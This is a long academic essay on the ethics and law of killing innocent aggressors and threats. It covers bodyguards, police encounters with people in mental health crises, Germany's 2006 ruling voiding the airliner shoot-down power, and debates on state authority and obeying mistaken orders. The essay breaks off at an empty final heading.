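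In the Secret Service's *Retired Special Agent McCarthy Recalls Infamous March Day* (2025), McCarthy says his actions were "solely based upon training". He had the assignment only because he lost a coin toss with a colleague. If the coin had landed the other way, the colleague would have had the duty to shield Reagan, whatever either man felt about him. Role morality therefore avoids Thomson's objection that a bore whom nobody loves would have nobody to defend him, since a protective detail would defend him just as it would a charming man.

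An agent's duty to risk dying for the person he protects does not imply that he may kill a passer-by for that person, because the passer-by's life, unlike his own, is not his to risk. If anything, the duty removes one reason he might have had for killing. People may sometimes give their own lives extra weight, but an agent has agreed to give up some of that weight while he is on duty.

Suppose an agent is standing on a ledge halfway down the well. He can push the passer-by to safety as she falls, but with a one in five chance of falling to his own death. He could instead kill her with the ray gun, which would save the president at no risk to himself. Must he push her rather than shoot? He could fairly say that he agreed to risk his life for the president, not for the passer-by. On Fabre's account, a bodyguard owes it to the client to accept greater burdens, so the passer-by cannot claim that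 he owes this to her.

She can appeal to other duties. Everyone has to accept some risk rather than kill an innocent person, even if they never promised to. An agent also works for a state that has a duty to protect her as well as the president, and the state trains and equips him to handle dangers that other people could reasonably refuse to face. A private bodyguard could more justifiably say that he works only for his client. It is hard to say exactly how much risk an agent must accept for her sake. Certain death is probably too much, but a one-in-five chance of death does not seem obviously excessive when the alternative is killing her.

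### When several people can stop the threat

Defensive force has to be necessary, so someone who could stop an attacker by stunning him may not kill him. *Necessity and Other-Defence* concerns what this requires when several people could stop the same attack. Suppose an agent can stop an attacker by inflicting either ten or five units of harm, and a colleague can do it with three. On an agent-centred view of necessity, people need only choose the least harmful of their own options, so the agent may inflict five units. On a target-centred view, three units are enough to stop the attack, so the agent should leave it to the colleague if the colleague is willing.

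The paper defends the target-centred view by arguing that defensive harm is meant to prevent injustice, not to punish. An attacker should therefore not suffer more than necessary just because one person acts instead of another. In one example, a careful driver's car veers towards a pedestrian, who can destroy it with a grenade. Someone else can and will stop the car with spike strips, which will only injure the driver. The pedestrian may not throw the grenade, even if the driver is liable to defensive harm.

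Bodyguards usually work in teams, so they are often in this position. Once Antenucci and the agents could hold Hinckley, nobody needed to shoot him. The other agents may not have held their fire for his sake, however. One had raised his gun but could not shoot safely, which suggests he was worried about hitting somebody else. On the target-centred view, the agents would have had a reason to hold fire even if there had been no one else to hit.

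Defenders often do not know what others will do. In two further examples, a runaway trolley is heading for a man who can divert it only by injuring a bystander, while a rescuer who could stop it harmlessly is taking her time. If the trolley would kill him, he may divert it at once, even though this will break the bystander's leg. If it would only break his legs, and diverting it would break the bystander's foot, he may have to wait and take the risk. A president's guards usually face a threat to life, so they will often be permitted to act before they are sure what their colleagues will do. But because they practise together, they have better grounds than strangers for relying on each other. The paper also suggests that people may have a duty to reduce such uncertainty by influencing what others do. For a protective detail, this would include agreeing in advance who will restrain an attacker.

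The paper sets aside cases in which the less harmful rescue would place too great a burden on the rescuer, which are the cases where a guard's duties matter most. Suppose a man in psychosis runs at a senator with a knife. A passer-by with a gun could tackle him instead of shooting, but she would have a one in five chance of being killed, which we can suppose is more than anyone can demand of her. An agent with training and a protective vest would have only a one in a hundred chance of being killed. If the agent is there and will tackle the man, nobody needs to shoot him, so the agent's duty limits both his own permission to shoot and the passer-by's.

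A believer in role morality could object that tackling the man is slightly less safe for the senator. Suppose the senator has a 5 per cent chance of dying if the agent tackles the man and a 1 per cent chance if he shoots, and that shooting is certain to kill the man. Shooting leads to 1.01 expected deaths, compared with 0.06 for tackling, including the risk to the agent. If the attacker were guilty, the agent could perhaps refuse to expose the senator to any extra danger. But if the agent knows that the man is innocent, a role requiring him to shoot would be very hard to justify to anyone who might one day become psychotic.

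The officers who shot Carey also had colleagues around them, and barriers blocked the road ahead of her. The Capitol Police officer she reversed towards was already running out of the way when he began to fire. The Justice Department's 2022 rules, which do not bind the Secret Service, forbid officers to shoot at a vehicle that threatens people if another reasonable defence appears to exist, including moving out of its path. The Department of Homeland Security's current policy tells officers to avoid unreasonably putting themselves where they have no alternative to deadly force. Officers may be doing so when they run up to a car whose driver has already rammed two police vehicles.

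On the other hand, Carey had driven at officers more than once and might have hurt someone else if she had got away. The officers had less than twenty seconds at the barriers to decide, and they did not know a child was in the car. Shooting Carey did not make the car safe for the child, who was still inside when it ran into a kiosk.

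## Police facing a person in psychosis

On 26 October 2020, Walter Wallace Jr., a 27-year-old man in a mental health crisis, came out of his parents' home in Philadelphia holding a knife. His family had already called for help. Their lawyer said they had wanted an ambulance, while the police said they had received a call about a man screaming with a knife (Lauer, 2020, *Attorneys for the family of shooting victim Walter Wallace provide update*). In one recorded call, a woman asked for officers and said her brother was hitting their parents (Deliso, 2020, *Body camera footage shows 'graphic' police shooting of Walter Wallace Jr*). The lawyer and the police may both be right, because Wallace's mother said the family had needed the police three times that day.

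Two officers backed into the street with their guns drawn as Walter Wallace Jr. followed them around a parked car, holding a knife. His mother begged the officers not to shoot. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly to pay $2.5 million to Walter Wallace Jr.'s family* (2021), they told him 23 times to drop the knife and then fired 14 shots. Less than a minute had passed since he came outside. Neither officer had a Taser. A year later, the city agreed to give every patrol officer one, and two days after that it settled the family's lawsuit.

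Wallace's wife had told the officers that he was bipolar, according to the family's lawyer (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2020). Bipolar disorder can cause psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that may include delusions or hallucinations. It is unclear whether Wallace was psychotic, so he may have been an innocent aggressor or partly responsible for what he did.

### How often this happens

American police killed at least 1,314 people in 2025, according to *U.S. Police Violence in 2025* (2026), a report by Campaign Zero, which campaigns against police violence. About one in five, or 260 people, showed signs of mental or behavioural health problems other than drug or alcohol use. In 231 of those cases, somebody had called the police.

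Campaign Zero's researchers work mainly from news articles, and a second researcher checks each record. The researchers look for any mention of mental illness or a mental health crisis in news or official reports (Campaign Zero, *Data & Methodology*, 2024). The count therefore misses people whose illness went unmentioned and includes many who were not psychotic.

A separate organisation, also called Mapping Police Violence, counted 1,201 deaths in 2025. Only 116 followed reports of erratic behaviour or a mental health crisis, according to Davis Vanguard's *Mapping Police Violence* (2026), an article on a Californian news site. This figure is lower largely because it is based on why the police came, so someone like Wallace, whose relatives reported violence, could fall into another category.

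In *Mental and behavioral health characteristics among individuals injuriously shot by police*, Ward, Fix and colleagues (2025) studied 10,615 people whom police shot and wounded or killed between 2015 and 2020. They found signs of mental illness or substance use in 2,454 cases, and in 1,983 of those, public reports described violence or threats towards others. The closest match to the philosophers' innocent aggressor is the 437 people, about 73 a year, who threatened others and also seemed paranoid, disorganised or bizarre, or were hallucinating. Some of them may have been on drugs, and a person who knowingly takes a drug may bear some responsibility for its effects.

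The other 471 people did not threaten anyone else, as far as the reports show. About half of them showed only suicidal or self-harming behaviour. If the reports are right, nobody needed defending from them, and shooting them was wrong on every view of innocent threats.

### Four accounts of the same knife attack

Ben Jones, in *Police Obligations to Aggressors with Mental Illness*, compares four accounts of what officers owe to attackers whose mental illness both reduces their blame and puts them at greater risk of harm than other people. He cites 2023 figures showing that police shoot and kill about 1,000 people a year, more than one in five of whom are in a mental health crisis. Suppose a man with a severe mental illness is holding a knife and walking towards an officer.

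On what Jones calls the traditional account, the officer may shoot if he reasonably believes that nothing less will stop an unjust threat of death or serious injury, whatever the person's state of mind. Thomson takes this view of innocent aggressors, and American criminal law mostly follows it. Its defenders point out that officers have little time to judge how far someone is to blame. Jones replies that officers answering a mental health call often know that the person is ill. He also argues that society should give worse-off people priority when it distributes benefits, including protection from police violence. According to American data from 2015, people with serious mental illness were seven times more likely than others to be killed by police.

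This second argument is better suited to setting budgets than to judging knife attacks, because a person may have a strong claim to a larger share of police training without having any claim that the person he attacks should bear more risk. In *Self-Defense and Culpability*, Arneson (2018) objects to Thomson without relying on how benefits are distributed. He thinks a victim may kill almost any number of villains to save one life, but at most a few innocent aggressors. If he is right, innocence must matter. Steinhoff disagrees and would set no limit for innocent aggressors either.

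Kimberly Ferzan and Larry Alexander defend the culpability account, on which a person is liable to be killed only if they are to blame for the threat. If the man's illness leaves him blameless, the officer could have a lesser-evil justification for shooting him to save several people, but would have at most an excuse for shooting him to save one. Alexander suggests that this excuse is available only in self-defence, though Jones doubts that Alexander would apply the restriction to the police. Jones's main objection is that very few people benefit from the account, because mental illness usually reduces blame without removing it, and the account makes a man with the slightest blame as liable as a hired killer.

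Jones takes the vulnerability account from McMahan, who argued that soldiers should accept extra risks to spare child soldiers, partly because such children have already suffered greatly. On this account, the man in the knife attack is less liable because people with his illness are more exposed to harm, regardless of how much he is to blame. Jones tests the account with cases that separate vulnerability from blame. A small child from a safe and prosperous country who picks up a deadly weapon seems to deserve as much restraint as a child soldier. And it is doubtful that an innocent victim must take greater risks to spare a fully culpable attacker because he belongs to a mistreated group, since remedying that mistreatment is the state's job.

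Jones's fusion account bases the man's liability on how much he is to blame, and what public institutions owe him on how vulnerable he is. The less he is to blame, the harder the officer must try to avoid killing him. The officer's department must also train and equip its officers so that they seldom have to choose whether to kill.

Quong objects to any view on which liability comes in degrees. Suppose the man will certainly kill the officer unless the officer kills him. Either the man is liable to be killed, in which case his reduced blame has made no difference, or the officer must let himself be killed. Jones answers that reduced blame narrows the circumstances in which the man is liable to deadly force. His reduced blame matters when the officer has some chance of stopping him another way, as officers often do.

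### How much risk an officer must accept

Jones revises the requirement that defensive force be necessary. Following Lazar, he says officers should choose the option with the least "morally weighted harm", which takes into account how likely each harm is and how far the person who suffers it is to blame. The usual view only forbids a more harmful option if a gentler one is at least as likely to work. Jones thinks it is plainly wrong that this view would allow an officer to shoot when shooting has a 95 per cent chance of stopping the attack and calming the man down has a 94 per cent chance.

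The idea can be put as a formula. Let k be the amount by which shooting raises the man's chance of dying, and r the amount by which backing away and continuing to talk raises the officer's. Let w be the weight of killing the man, with the officer's death weighted at 1. Ignoring injuries, the officer should back away if r < w × k. Jones does not give numbers for the weights, so those used here are illustrative. Suppose k is 0.8. If the man is a hired killer and w is 0.01, the officer should back away only if doing so adds less than 0.8 percentage points to his risk of dying. If the man is only slightly to blame and w is 0.25, the limit is 20 points.

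The formula is much harder to accept when the man is completely innocent. His death then seems to matter as much as the officer's, so w is at least 1, and the officer would have to accept up to 80 points of extra risk. Jones does not ask this of anyone. When an officer must either kill an innocent aggressor or die, he leaves open whether shooting is justified, permitted or merely excused, and says only that nobody should blame or punish the officer. To show that shooting is permitted, Jones would need something like Quong's view that people may give their own lives extra weight. If the officer could count his own life twice, for example, he would have to accept only up to 40 points of extra risk.

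This extra weight does not help an officer who is defending someone else. If the man is about to stab his sister, an officer without the extra weight would have to let her run a greater risk than he would have to run himself, which seems backwards. Jones notes that people tend to find police shootings easier to justify when a civilian is in danger. The likely reason is that officers have agreed to run risks for the public and the sister has not. But that only explains why officers should accept more risk to themselves. They still need a justification for killing one innocent person to save another.

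Jones makes an exception for people like Wallace's mother, who stepped into danger to protect her son. He thinks officers should not treat the risk she chose as a reason to shoot Wallace. Parry's argument about refusing defence supports this conclusion, but it does not settle what the officers could do to protect themselves.

Jones thinks shooting Wallace was probably unnecessary even for that purpose. In the ten years to 2021, attackers with knives killed four American police officers. That number might be low because officers shoot readily, but Jones points out that British officers, who rarely use guns, rarely die in knife attacks either. In 2023 British police fatally shot nobody with a knife, while officers in Los Angeles County shot dead 15 people who reportedly had one, according to Mapping Police Violence. These figures leave out officers who survived with serious injuries, so they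 understate how dangerous restraint might be for officers. They still suggest that a knife is usually a much smaller threat to an officer than a gun.

Jones discusses another shooting from 2020, in which two deputies in Florida faced Adrean Stephenson, a frail 63-year-old woman who was suicidal. She held a knife to her neck and then pointed it at them. After less than a minute, and a Taser shot that failed to stop her, one of them shot her dead. Jones thinks they should have kept their distance and gone on talking, since she posed no immediate threat to anyone else. He asks whether the deputy would have fired so soon at a close relative. The deputy probably would not have, but people may take greater risks for their relatives than they owe to anyone else, so the comparison doesn't show how much risk an officer has a duty to take.

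### An officer's duty to the attacker

The sister's bodyguard would work only for her. She could try to vest her permission in him, and he would owe her brother only what everyone owes a stranger. A police officer, however, has a duty to protect them both. Wallace's relatives needed protection from him, but they were also asking for help for him. The officer is therefore like the guide hired by both Alice and Ben, whose contracts with them could not sensibly include a duty to kill either one. If the sister could vest her permission in the officer, her brother could fairly ask why the person sent to help him was treating his life as less important than hers.

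Role morality doesn't give the officer a reason to favour the sister either. Unlike a president's guards, who are supposed to be partial, the police are supposed to protect everyone, including violent people. That is why officers must restrain an attacker instead of shooting him if they safely can, and must get medical help for anyone they shoot. So although an officer's job includes stopping violence, it does not settle which person to save when he cannot save both.

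Arneson thinks that morality favours neither of two blameless people, and that ideally a coin flip would decide which of them is harmed. This is impractical for an officer during a knife attack. Still, if the brother is entirely blameless and will never hurt anyone again, it is hard to find a reason to favour the sister other than that he is the one attacking.

In a real emergency, there are usually further reasons to protect the victim. Davis thought that anyone may side with the victim of a psychotic attacker because the attacker is more likely to harm others later. An officer also rarely knows that an attacker is entirely blameless. If the brother may be partly responsible, the officer has some reason to favour the sister, who is not responsible at all. But an armed neighbour could act on both reasons, so they do not give the police a special permission.

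Officers who shoot people in psychosis are often defending themselves, and on Quong's view they need no one else's permission to do so. But an officer has a weaker claim to put his own life first than the client at the bottom of the well, who never agreed to be in danger. A Secret Service agent could object that he agreed to risk his life for the president, not for a passer-by. A police officer can't make that objection to a man whose family called the police to help him, because that man is one of the people the officer agreed to take risks for.

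### What the law requires

In December 2018, Kyle Hart was cutting his own throat with a knife at his home in Redwood City, California, when his wife called the police. As Judge VanDyke (2024) recounts in *Hart v. City of Redwood City*, two officers ran to the backyard and ordered Hart to drop the knife. He came towards them holding it out and crossed the yard in less than six seconds. One officer fired a Taser, but only one of its two probes hit Hart, so it had no effect. Her partner, Roman Gomez, fired five shots and killed him.

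Hart's family sued. The trial judge let the case against Gomez go ahead, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed. American courts treat a police shooting as a seizure, which the Constitution's Fourth Amendment requires to be reasonable. They consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person was resisting or fleeing, and above all whether he posed an immediate threat. The Ninth Circuit found that Hart posed such a threat. It treated his mental illness as one relevant circumstance, but repeated that it had "refused to create two tracks of excessive force analysis", one for the mentally ill and another for serious criminals.

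The decision is close to the traditional account, but it does not make mental illness irrelevant. VanDyke wrote that neither holding a knife nor ignoring an order would by itself have justified shooting Hart. The Ninth Circuit held in *Scott v. Smith* (2024) that officers had little reason to use force against a mentally ill man who threatened nobody and was not suspected of any crime. In *Singh v. City of Phoenix* (2024), it let a man sue an officer who had shot him while he was holding a knife to his own neck. Someone's illness can therefore affect what counts as reasonable when he is not threatening others, but it matters much less once he walks towards an officer with a knife in his hand.

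Plaintiffs also struggle to win such cases by arguing that officers should have avoided the confrontation. Hart's family said that Gomez and his partner could have put a patio table between themselves and Hart. The court dismissed this as speculation and said that bad tactics alone do not violate the Fourth Amendment. It added that Gomez would have been immune from the lawsuit anyway, because no earlier decision had clearly established that shooting someone in these circumstances was unlawful. *Police Officer's Use of Force on Person in Mental Health Crisis*, a 2025 summary of the case in a psychiatry journal, cites an earlier ruling for the principle that officers need not put themselves in danger, whether or not the suspect is mentally ill. Jones, by contrast, thinks officers should accept some extra danger to spare people who are ill.

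In *Barnes v. Felix*, Justice Kagan (2025) wrote for a unanimous US Supreme Court that judges must consider all the circumstances of a police shooting, including what happened before it. Officer Roberto Felix had stopped Ashtian Barnes near Houston over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, Felix jumped onto the car's doorsill and shot him (Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog, 2025). The lower courts had looked only at the last two seconds, when Felix was clinging to the moving car. The Supreme Court did not decide whether a shooting can be unreasonable because the officer helped create the danger.

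*Barnes* should make it easier for families to bring up what officers knew about a person's illness and how long they tried to calm him. It probably would not have changed the outcome in *Hart*, because the Ninth Circuit had already considered the earlier events.

European law sets a stricter test. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights permits lethal force in defence of a person only when it is "absolutely necessary". In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), British soldiers had shot dead three members of the IRA, an Irish paramilitary group, in Gibraltar. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to shoot, but found by ten votes to nine that the United Kingdom had violated Article 2, mainly because of how the authorities had planned and controlled the operation. A state can therefore be responsible for a killing even when the person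 who fired is not. This test fits a case like Wallace's, in which the city had sent two officers without Tasers to confront a man holding a knife.

In 2008, two officers in San Francisco retreated from the room of Teresa Sheehan, a mentally ill woman who had threatened them with a knife. They went back in before more officers arrived and shot her several times. The Supreme Court later declined to decide whether a federal disability law requires police to make allowances for people who are mentally ill and violent. Jones takes no position on how to interpret that statute, but he thinks American law should require such allowances and hold police accountable for failing to make them.

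### Preventing the confrontation

Cities can reduce these confrontations by sending someone other than the police. Denver's STAR programme (Support Team Assisted Response) sends a mental health clinician and a paramedic to some emergency calls. Thomas Dee and Jaymes Pyne (2022) studied its first six months, when its teams answered 748 calls. They compared eight police precincts that had the service with the rest of the city, before and after it began. Reports of the minor offences STAR was designed to address, such as trespassing and public disorder, fell by 34 per cent, and they found no effect on more serious crime. Jones calls this early research promising.

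The study did not measure police killings, which are too rare to learn much about from six months of data in one city. STAR did not take calls that involved weapons or violence, and CAHOOTS, an older programme in Eugene, Oregon, relied on the police for such calls. Probably neither service would have answered the last call about Wallace. But the family had reportedly called twice already that day, and a clinician might have been able to help before he picked up a knife.

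Ward and colleagues found that a clinician or other civilian responder was present at only 1 per cent of shootings involving mental illness or substance use. This does not show that clinicians prevent shootings, because the data contain no encounters that ended peacefully and dispatchers may keep clinicians away from the most dangerous calls. In the same study, only 23 per cent of these shootings began with a call about a suicidal person or a behavioural health crisis. Many of the others began as domestic incidents or disturbances, so dispatchers would have to recognise a crisis that the caller had not described as one.

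Police will still have to answer some of these calls, so their training and equipment matter. The most common American reform is Crisis Intervention Team training, which teaches officers about mental illness and how to calm people down. Jones reports little evidence that it reduces injuries or deaths, and notes that the deputies who faced Stephenson had 120 hours of it between them. He thinks it cannot do much while departments also teach the "21-foot rule", under which officers should shoot an attacker with a knife or club who comes within 21 feet. He would prefer officers to learn to keep their distance, and wants departments to create specialist teams that give priority to people who are ill. In Britain in 2011, officers surrounded a mentally ill man carrying a machete and kept back until colleagues arrived with shields and disarmed him.

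Better training may make officers safer as well. Robin Engel and colleagues (2022) studied a course in Louisville, Kentucky, that taught officers to use time, distance and cover with people in crisis who do not have guns. Police divisions took the course at different times, so the researchers could compare trained officers with those not yet trained. Use of force fell by about 28 per cent, injuries to members of the public by 26 per cent and injuries to officers by 36 per cent. The study covered all uses of force, most of which are not shootings, so it cannot show that the training saved lives. But if restraint often makes officers safer, they will have to choose less often between their own safety and an attacker's life.

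Time and distance cannot help an officer who opens a door and finds a man in psychosis already stabbing his sister. If shooting the man is the only way to save her, the officer has to decide whether the chance that the man will attack someone else, or is partly responsible for the stabbing, justifies killing him.

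## The hijacked airliner and the limits of state authority

Unlike a police officer who walks in on a stabbing and must decide at once whether to shoot, a parliament can decide years in advance, after a public debate, whom officials may kill. If public authority can justify killing innocent people to save others, a law of this kind should be one of the clearest examples. In 2004 the German parliament passed a bill allowing the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner, with its passengers aboard, to stop the hijackers from using it as a weapon. The bill became law in January 2005, and thirteen months later Germany's highest constitutional court declared the power void.

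### What the law allowed

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) describes two events behind the law: the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a hijacking on 5 January 2003. In the second, an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to fly into the European Central Bank's headquarters unless he could make a telephone call to the United States. The authorities evacuated the city centre. After about half an hour it became clear that he was a confused man acting alone. He landed once his demand had been met, and did not resist arrest.

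The Aviation Security Act required the air force to first monitor a suspicious aircraft and try to warn and redirect it. If that failed, pilots could force it off course, force it to land, threaten to use force or fire warning shots. Section 14(3) allowed them to shoot it down only if the circumstances showed that someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could avert the danger. Only the defence minister, or the minister's stand-in, could give the order.

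Six people who often flew challenged the act, arguing that it allowed the state to deliberately kill the victims of a crime. The court agreed. It also found that parliament had lacked the power to pass section 14(3), because the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons when helping with disasters. That defect was enough to void the whole section, but parliament could have removed it by amending the constitution. An amendment could not have removed the objection to killing the passengers, because the court based it partly on human dignity, which the German constitution protects even against amendment.

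### Passengers and attackers

The constitution allows parliament to limit the right to life by statute, but any limit must respect human dignity. The court takes this to mean the state may not treat a person as a "mere object". Hijackers already treat their passengers as objects, and in the court's view a state that shoots the plane down does too, because it kills the passengers as a means of saving others while they are helpless to avoid it.

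The court reached the opposite conclusion about a plane with only attackers aboard. Attackers have chosen their actions, and holding them responsible respects them as people who make their own decisions. They can save themselves at any time by turning away or landing. If the authorities are unsure what they intend, the attackers are responsible for that too, since they created the doubt and can easily remove it. Shooting down the plane would therefore be compatible with the attackers' right to life, although officials would still have to consider people whom the wreckage might hit.

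This reasoning fits a terrorist better than the man over Frankfurt. In explaining the bill, the government mentioned that mentally unstable people might cause such incidents. Someone in psychosis who is alone in a stolen plane is an innocent aggressor, and it is doubtful that the state can hold him to a choice he was unable to make. The court says more generally that the state may defend people against an unlawful attack, which might cover him. But then the court would need a different explanation of why killing him respects his dignity.

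### Arguments for shooting

Some supporters of the law argued that the passengers' rights should not block it, because anyone who boards a plane accepts the risk that the state may have to shoot it down. The court called this an "entirely preposterous fiction". The court is surely right, because people don't agree to a risk just by knowing about it, just as people who walk home through a dangerous district have not agreed to be robbed.

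Others argued that the passengers were doomed anyway. The court replied that people's lives and dignity have the same protection however long they have left to live. It added that officials could seldom be certain that the passengers would die. On 11 September, the fourth plane crashed in Pennsylvania, possibly because passengers had forced it off course.

The first reply shows that killing doomed passengers still wrongs them, since a doctor can murder a patient who has only an hour to live. But it does not fully answer a lesser-evil justification, because losing a few minutes of life is normally a smaller harm than losing several decades, even if both people's lives are equally valuable. That difference matters if the state should compare harms, but the court thinks that respecting the passengers rules out the comparison.

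According to another argument, people trapped in a plane that hijackers are using as a weapon become part of the weapon. The court said this treats human beings as parts of a thing. The argument is also a poor description of the danger, because the plane would do about as much damage without passengers.

The court left open whether people could ever have a duty to sacrifice their lives to save the community and its legal order from destruction, because the act did not deal with dangers of that kind. The court also held that the state's duty to protect people on the ground could not justify shooting down the plane. The state has wide discretion over how to carry out that duty, but it may use only lawful means, and the passengers also have a right to its protection.

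The court also counted uncertainty against the law. It accepted a pilots' association's evidence that interceptors could not safely get very close to a suspicious plane, and that even a pilot who could see it would usually be guessing at the hijackers' aims. It also accepted cabin crew's evidence that messages could easily go wrong on their way from the cabin to the cockpit and then to the ground.

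How much such uncertainty matters depends on how many people are in danger on the ground. Suppose a plane carrying 100 innocent people will crash and kill them and 500 others on the ground if the alarm is genuine, but will land safely if it is false. Shooting the plane down kills the 100 either way. If p is the probability that the alarm is genuine, holding fire leads to 600p expected deaths, so shooting saves lives on average whenever p is above one in six. If only two people on the ground are in danger, p has to be above 98 per cent. Anyone who thinks killing is worse than letting die will set both thresholds higher. Even so, with a full stadium below, uncertainty alone would not rule out shooting. The court's stronger objection is that the state may not authorise anyone to kill innocent passengers for the sake of other people, and this would apply even if officials knew what was going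 to happen.

### The pilot who fires anyway

The court expressly declined to say how criminal law should treat a shooting that had been carried out, or the order for it. It decided only that parliament could not make the killing lawful. A pilot who fired could therefore not rely on the statute, but a criminal court might still excuse him. The German criminal code excuses some people who break the law to save themselves, a relative or someone close to them from death. This would not normally cover a pilot who was saving strangers, so he would need an excuse that the code does not contain. Such an excuse would spare him punishment but would not show that he was permitted to fire.

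In 2012, Germany's full Federal Constitutional Court changed the rules on military force. It held that the armed forces could use military weapons in exceptional catastrophes, but even in an emergency, only the whole cabinet could decide to deploy them. In 2013, the court declared a separate challenge to the shoot-down power moot because that power had been void since 2006. Neither decision allowed the state to shoot down a plane carrying innocent passengers.

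### How the passengers differ from the passer-by

The airline passengers are arguably not threats themselves. They are inside a plane that will kill people, but they contribute nothing to the danger, whereas the passer-by in the well will kill the client with her own body. The passengers are more like the innocent people whom Lazar's marauders tied to their horses, or the person standing in the line of fire in McMahan's example. Someone who thinks a victim may kill an innocent threat could therefore consistently deny that an office worker in the target building may shoot down the plane to save himself.

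The difference also casts doubt on the court's claim that the state would be using the passengers. On Quong's test it would not be, because shooting down the plane would work just as well if they were not on board. Their deaths would be a foreseen side effect of destroying the plane. It is easier to defend the court's objection that the state would be deciding, for other people's benefit, that innocent people with a claim to its protection should die.

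That complaint also applies to the passer-by, since the court distinguished passengers from attackers by their responsibility and she has none. Killing her is harder to justify than shooting down the plane, which might save far more people than it kills and whose passengers would probably die soon anyway. Shooting her saves only one person, and she would otherwise survive. If the state may not authorise killing the passengers, it is hard to see how it could authorise a guard to kill her.

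Thomson could reply that the passer-by is about to violate the client's right to life, while the passengers are not about to violate anyone's. The court's answer to the argument that passengers are part of the weapon does not refute this. The passengers do not make the plane dangerous, but the passer-by will crush the client, and we can say so without denying that the passer-by is a person. The judgment therefore supports people who already think the passer-by has kept her right not to be killed, but it gives them no new argument against Thomson.

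Many people will think the court was wrong, at least about a plane heading for a stadium. But if their reason is that so many lives are at stake, it does not justify a guard in killing when he can save only one person. He needs an argument that the state's authority itself affects whether he may kill.

### Defenders as temporary officials

One such argument starts from the idea that private defenders already exercise the state's authority. Thorburn (2008), in *Justifications, Powers, and Authority*, argues that the criminal law treats force as justified only when someone with the legal power to decide whether it is justified has decided that it is. A prison officer may not punish an offender before a court has passed sentence, even if the court later imposes the same punishment. Often one person decides and another acts, as when a ship's captain orders the crew to throw cargo overboard in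 a storm. The German act likewise had the minister decide and the pilot fire.

People who defend themselves seem to be an exception, since nobody has appointed them. Thorburn replies that they are at the bottom of an official hierarchy. A police officer may normally search a house without a warrant only when there is no time to get one, and citizens may likewise use force only when they cannot turn to the police. While the emergency lasts, they act as public officials "pro tempore". Thorburn adds that many of these citizens are private security staff, so a bodyguard who shoots an attacker would be a temporary official too.

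This probably takes away the client's permission rather than giving the guard at the well the authority he needs. Thorburn thinks officials must treat the people they serve fairly and may not favour some of them arbitrarily. If the client has the ray gun and becomes a temporary official by firing it, the client must be fair to the passer-by too. A judge may not decide a case to which she is a party, and it would be odd if a temporary official could decide in favour of his own life simply because it was his. Thorburn's theory does not refute Quong's, because it describes Anglo-American criminal law and leaves aside what private citizens may morally do, but it offers very little support for a partial guard.

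Gardner (2010), in *Justification under Authority*, denies that self-defence is the exercise of a power. Exercising a power changes what other people may or must do. A valid arrest, for example, gives the suspect a duty to submit and bystanders a duty not to interfere. Someone who fights off an attacker changes nobody's duties in this way and only uses a permission that the law gives to everyone. If she is prosecuted, her judgement does not bind the court, which decides for itself whether the force was necessary and proportionate, with some allowance for the pressure she was under.

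Gardner also thinks that Thorburn has the relationship between officials and citizens backwards. He argues that in English law, officials are subject to the same law as everyone else and need special legal authority to do what others may not. His view is more convincing than Thorburn's, at least about defensive force, and it fits the American rules that let a Secret Service agent and a customs officer shoot on the same conditions. If Gardner is right, a guard does not gain permission to kill an innocent threat merely by working for the state. Parliament would have to create that permission separately, as the German parliament tried to do for pilots.

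Arrest shows that the state can authorise an official to harm someone who has done nothing wrong. In Gardner's account, a police officer may validly arrest a person on reasonable suspicion, and the person has to submit even if he is innocent. But he can then challenge the suspicion, and a court can release him if it was mistaken. The passer-by would have no later chance to object, and the guard doesn't suspect her of anything.

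### Obeying a mistaken order

Even if the state is wrong to order a killing, the person who receives the order may have a duty to obey it. Renzo (2018) argues in *Political Authority and Unjust Wars* that when a legitimate state acting in good faith orders its members to fight, they acquire an obligation to obey, even if the war is unjust. Other reasons can override this obligation. But as Estlund (2025) explains the view in *The Weight of Authority in War*, soldiers should not normally weigh the reasons against killing for themselves, because the decision to go to war belongs to the state. They may disobey if, after proper inquiry, they have good enough grounds to be confident that the order is unjust, but not merely because they believe it is, even if they are right.

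Estlund criticises the argument in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* but largely agrees with it. Renzo says that an obedient soldier in an unjust war may kill permissibly and still wrong the people he kills. Estlund finds this needlessly paradoxical. He would say that the state, not the soldier, wrongs the victims.

His more serious worry is how much an order can justify. If obeying would contribute to the collapse of civilisation, a soldier should not obey merely because he is not quite confident enough that the order is wrong. So an order cannot justify obedience when the stakes are high enough, and a critic can ask why killing innocent people does not already make them high enough.

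Estlund answers that the critics face a difficult case too. He imagines that a country called Crushia invades its neighbour, Nukraine, with at least a million soldiers, most of whom it has forced to fight. Drawing on estimates from the war in Ukraine, he supposes that they kill or severely injure 450,000 people. On average, each soldier harms at most 0.45 people during the whole war, and is an immediate danger to somebody for only a tiny part of it. Estlund also stipulates that there would be no great loss of life if Nukraine shot only the soldiers it could justify shooting to prevent death or injury. Under that restriction, it could shoot hardly any of them and would effectively have to surrender.

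Many people think that Nukraine may fight the conscripts. They may be less sure that a private citizen could permissibly shoot them without orders. If a soldier may shoot them but the citizen may not, the difference is due to the soldier's orders.

This is probably the best case for the view that authority can add a permission to kill people who are not responsible for a threat. But the Nukrainian soldiers are defending their country's independence, which its citizens share and which the state has a special claim to make decisions about. The guard is protecting one person's life, and a state has no similar claim to decide that this life matters more than the passer-by's.

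Estlund's defence of mistaken orders also covers only killings that would be permissible if the state's beliefs about the conflict were correct. He compares the soldier to a jailer who thinks a prisoner is innocent. Many people believe the jailer should not release the prisoner, because deciding guilt was the court's job. But nobody thinks the passer-by at the well is guilty, and the German parliament knew that its law would apply to innocent passengers. If either order would be wrong, it is because the state has misjudged what it may do to people it knows to be innocent. Someone can defer to a court's verdict about who committed a crime without having to defer to that judgement.

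In *Fighting Unjust Wars*, his 2025 reply to Estlund, Thomas Christiano and Christopher Kutz, Renzo says that the question is especially pressing when the victims are not subject to the authority that gave the order. Foreign soldiers are not subject to it, whereas the passer-by and the guard live under the same state. The passer-by has some duty to obey that state, which might seem to make killing her easier to justify, but the state also has a duty to protect her that it does not have in the same way towards enemy soldiers.

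### When an order is binding

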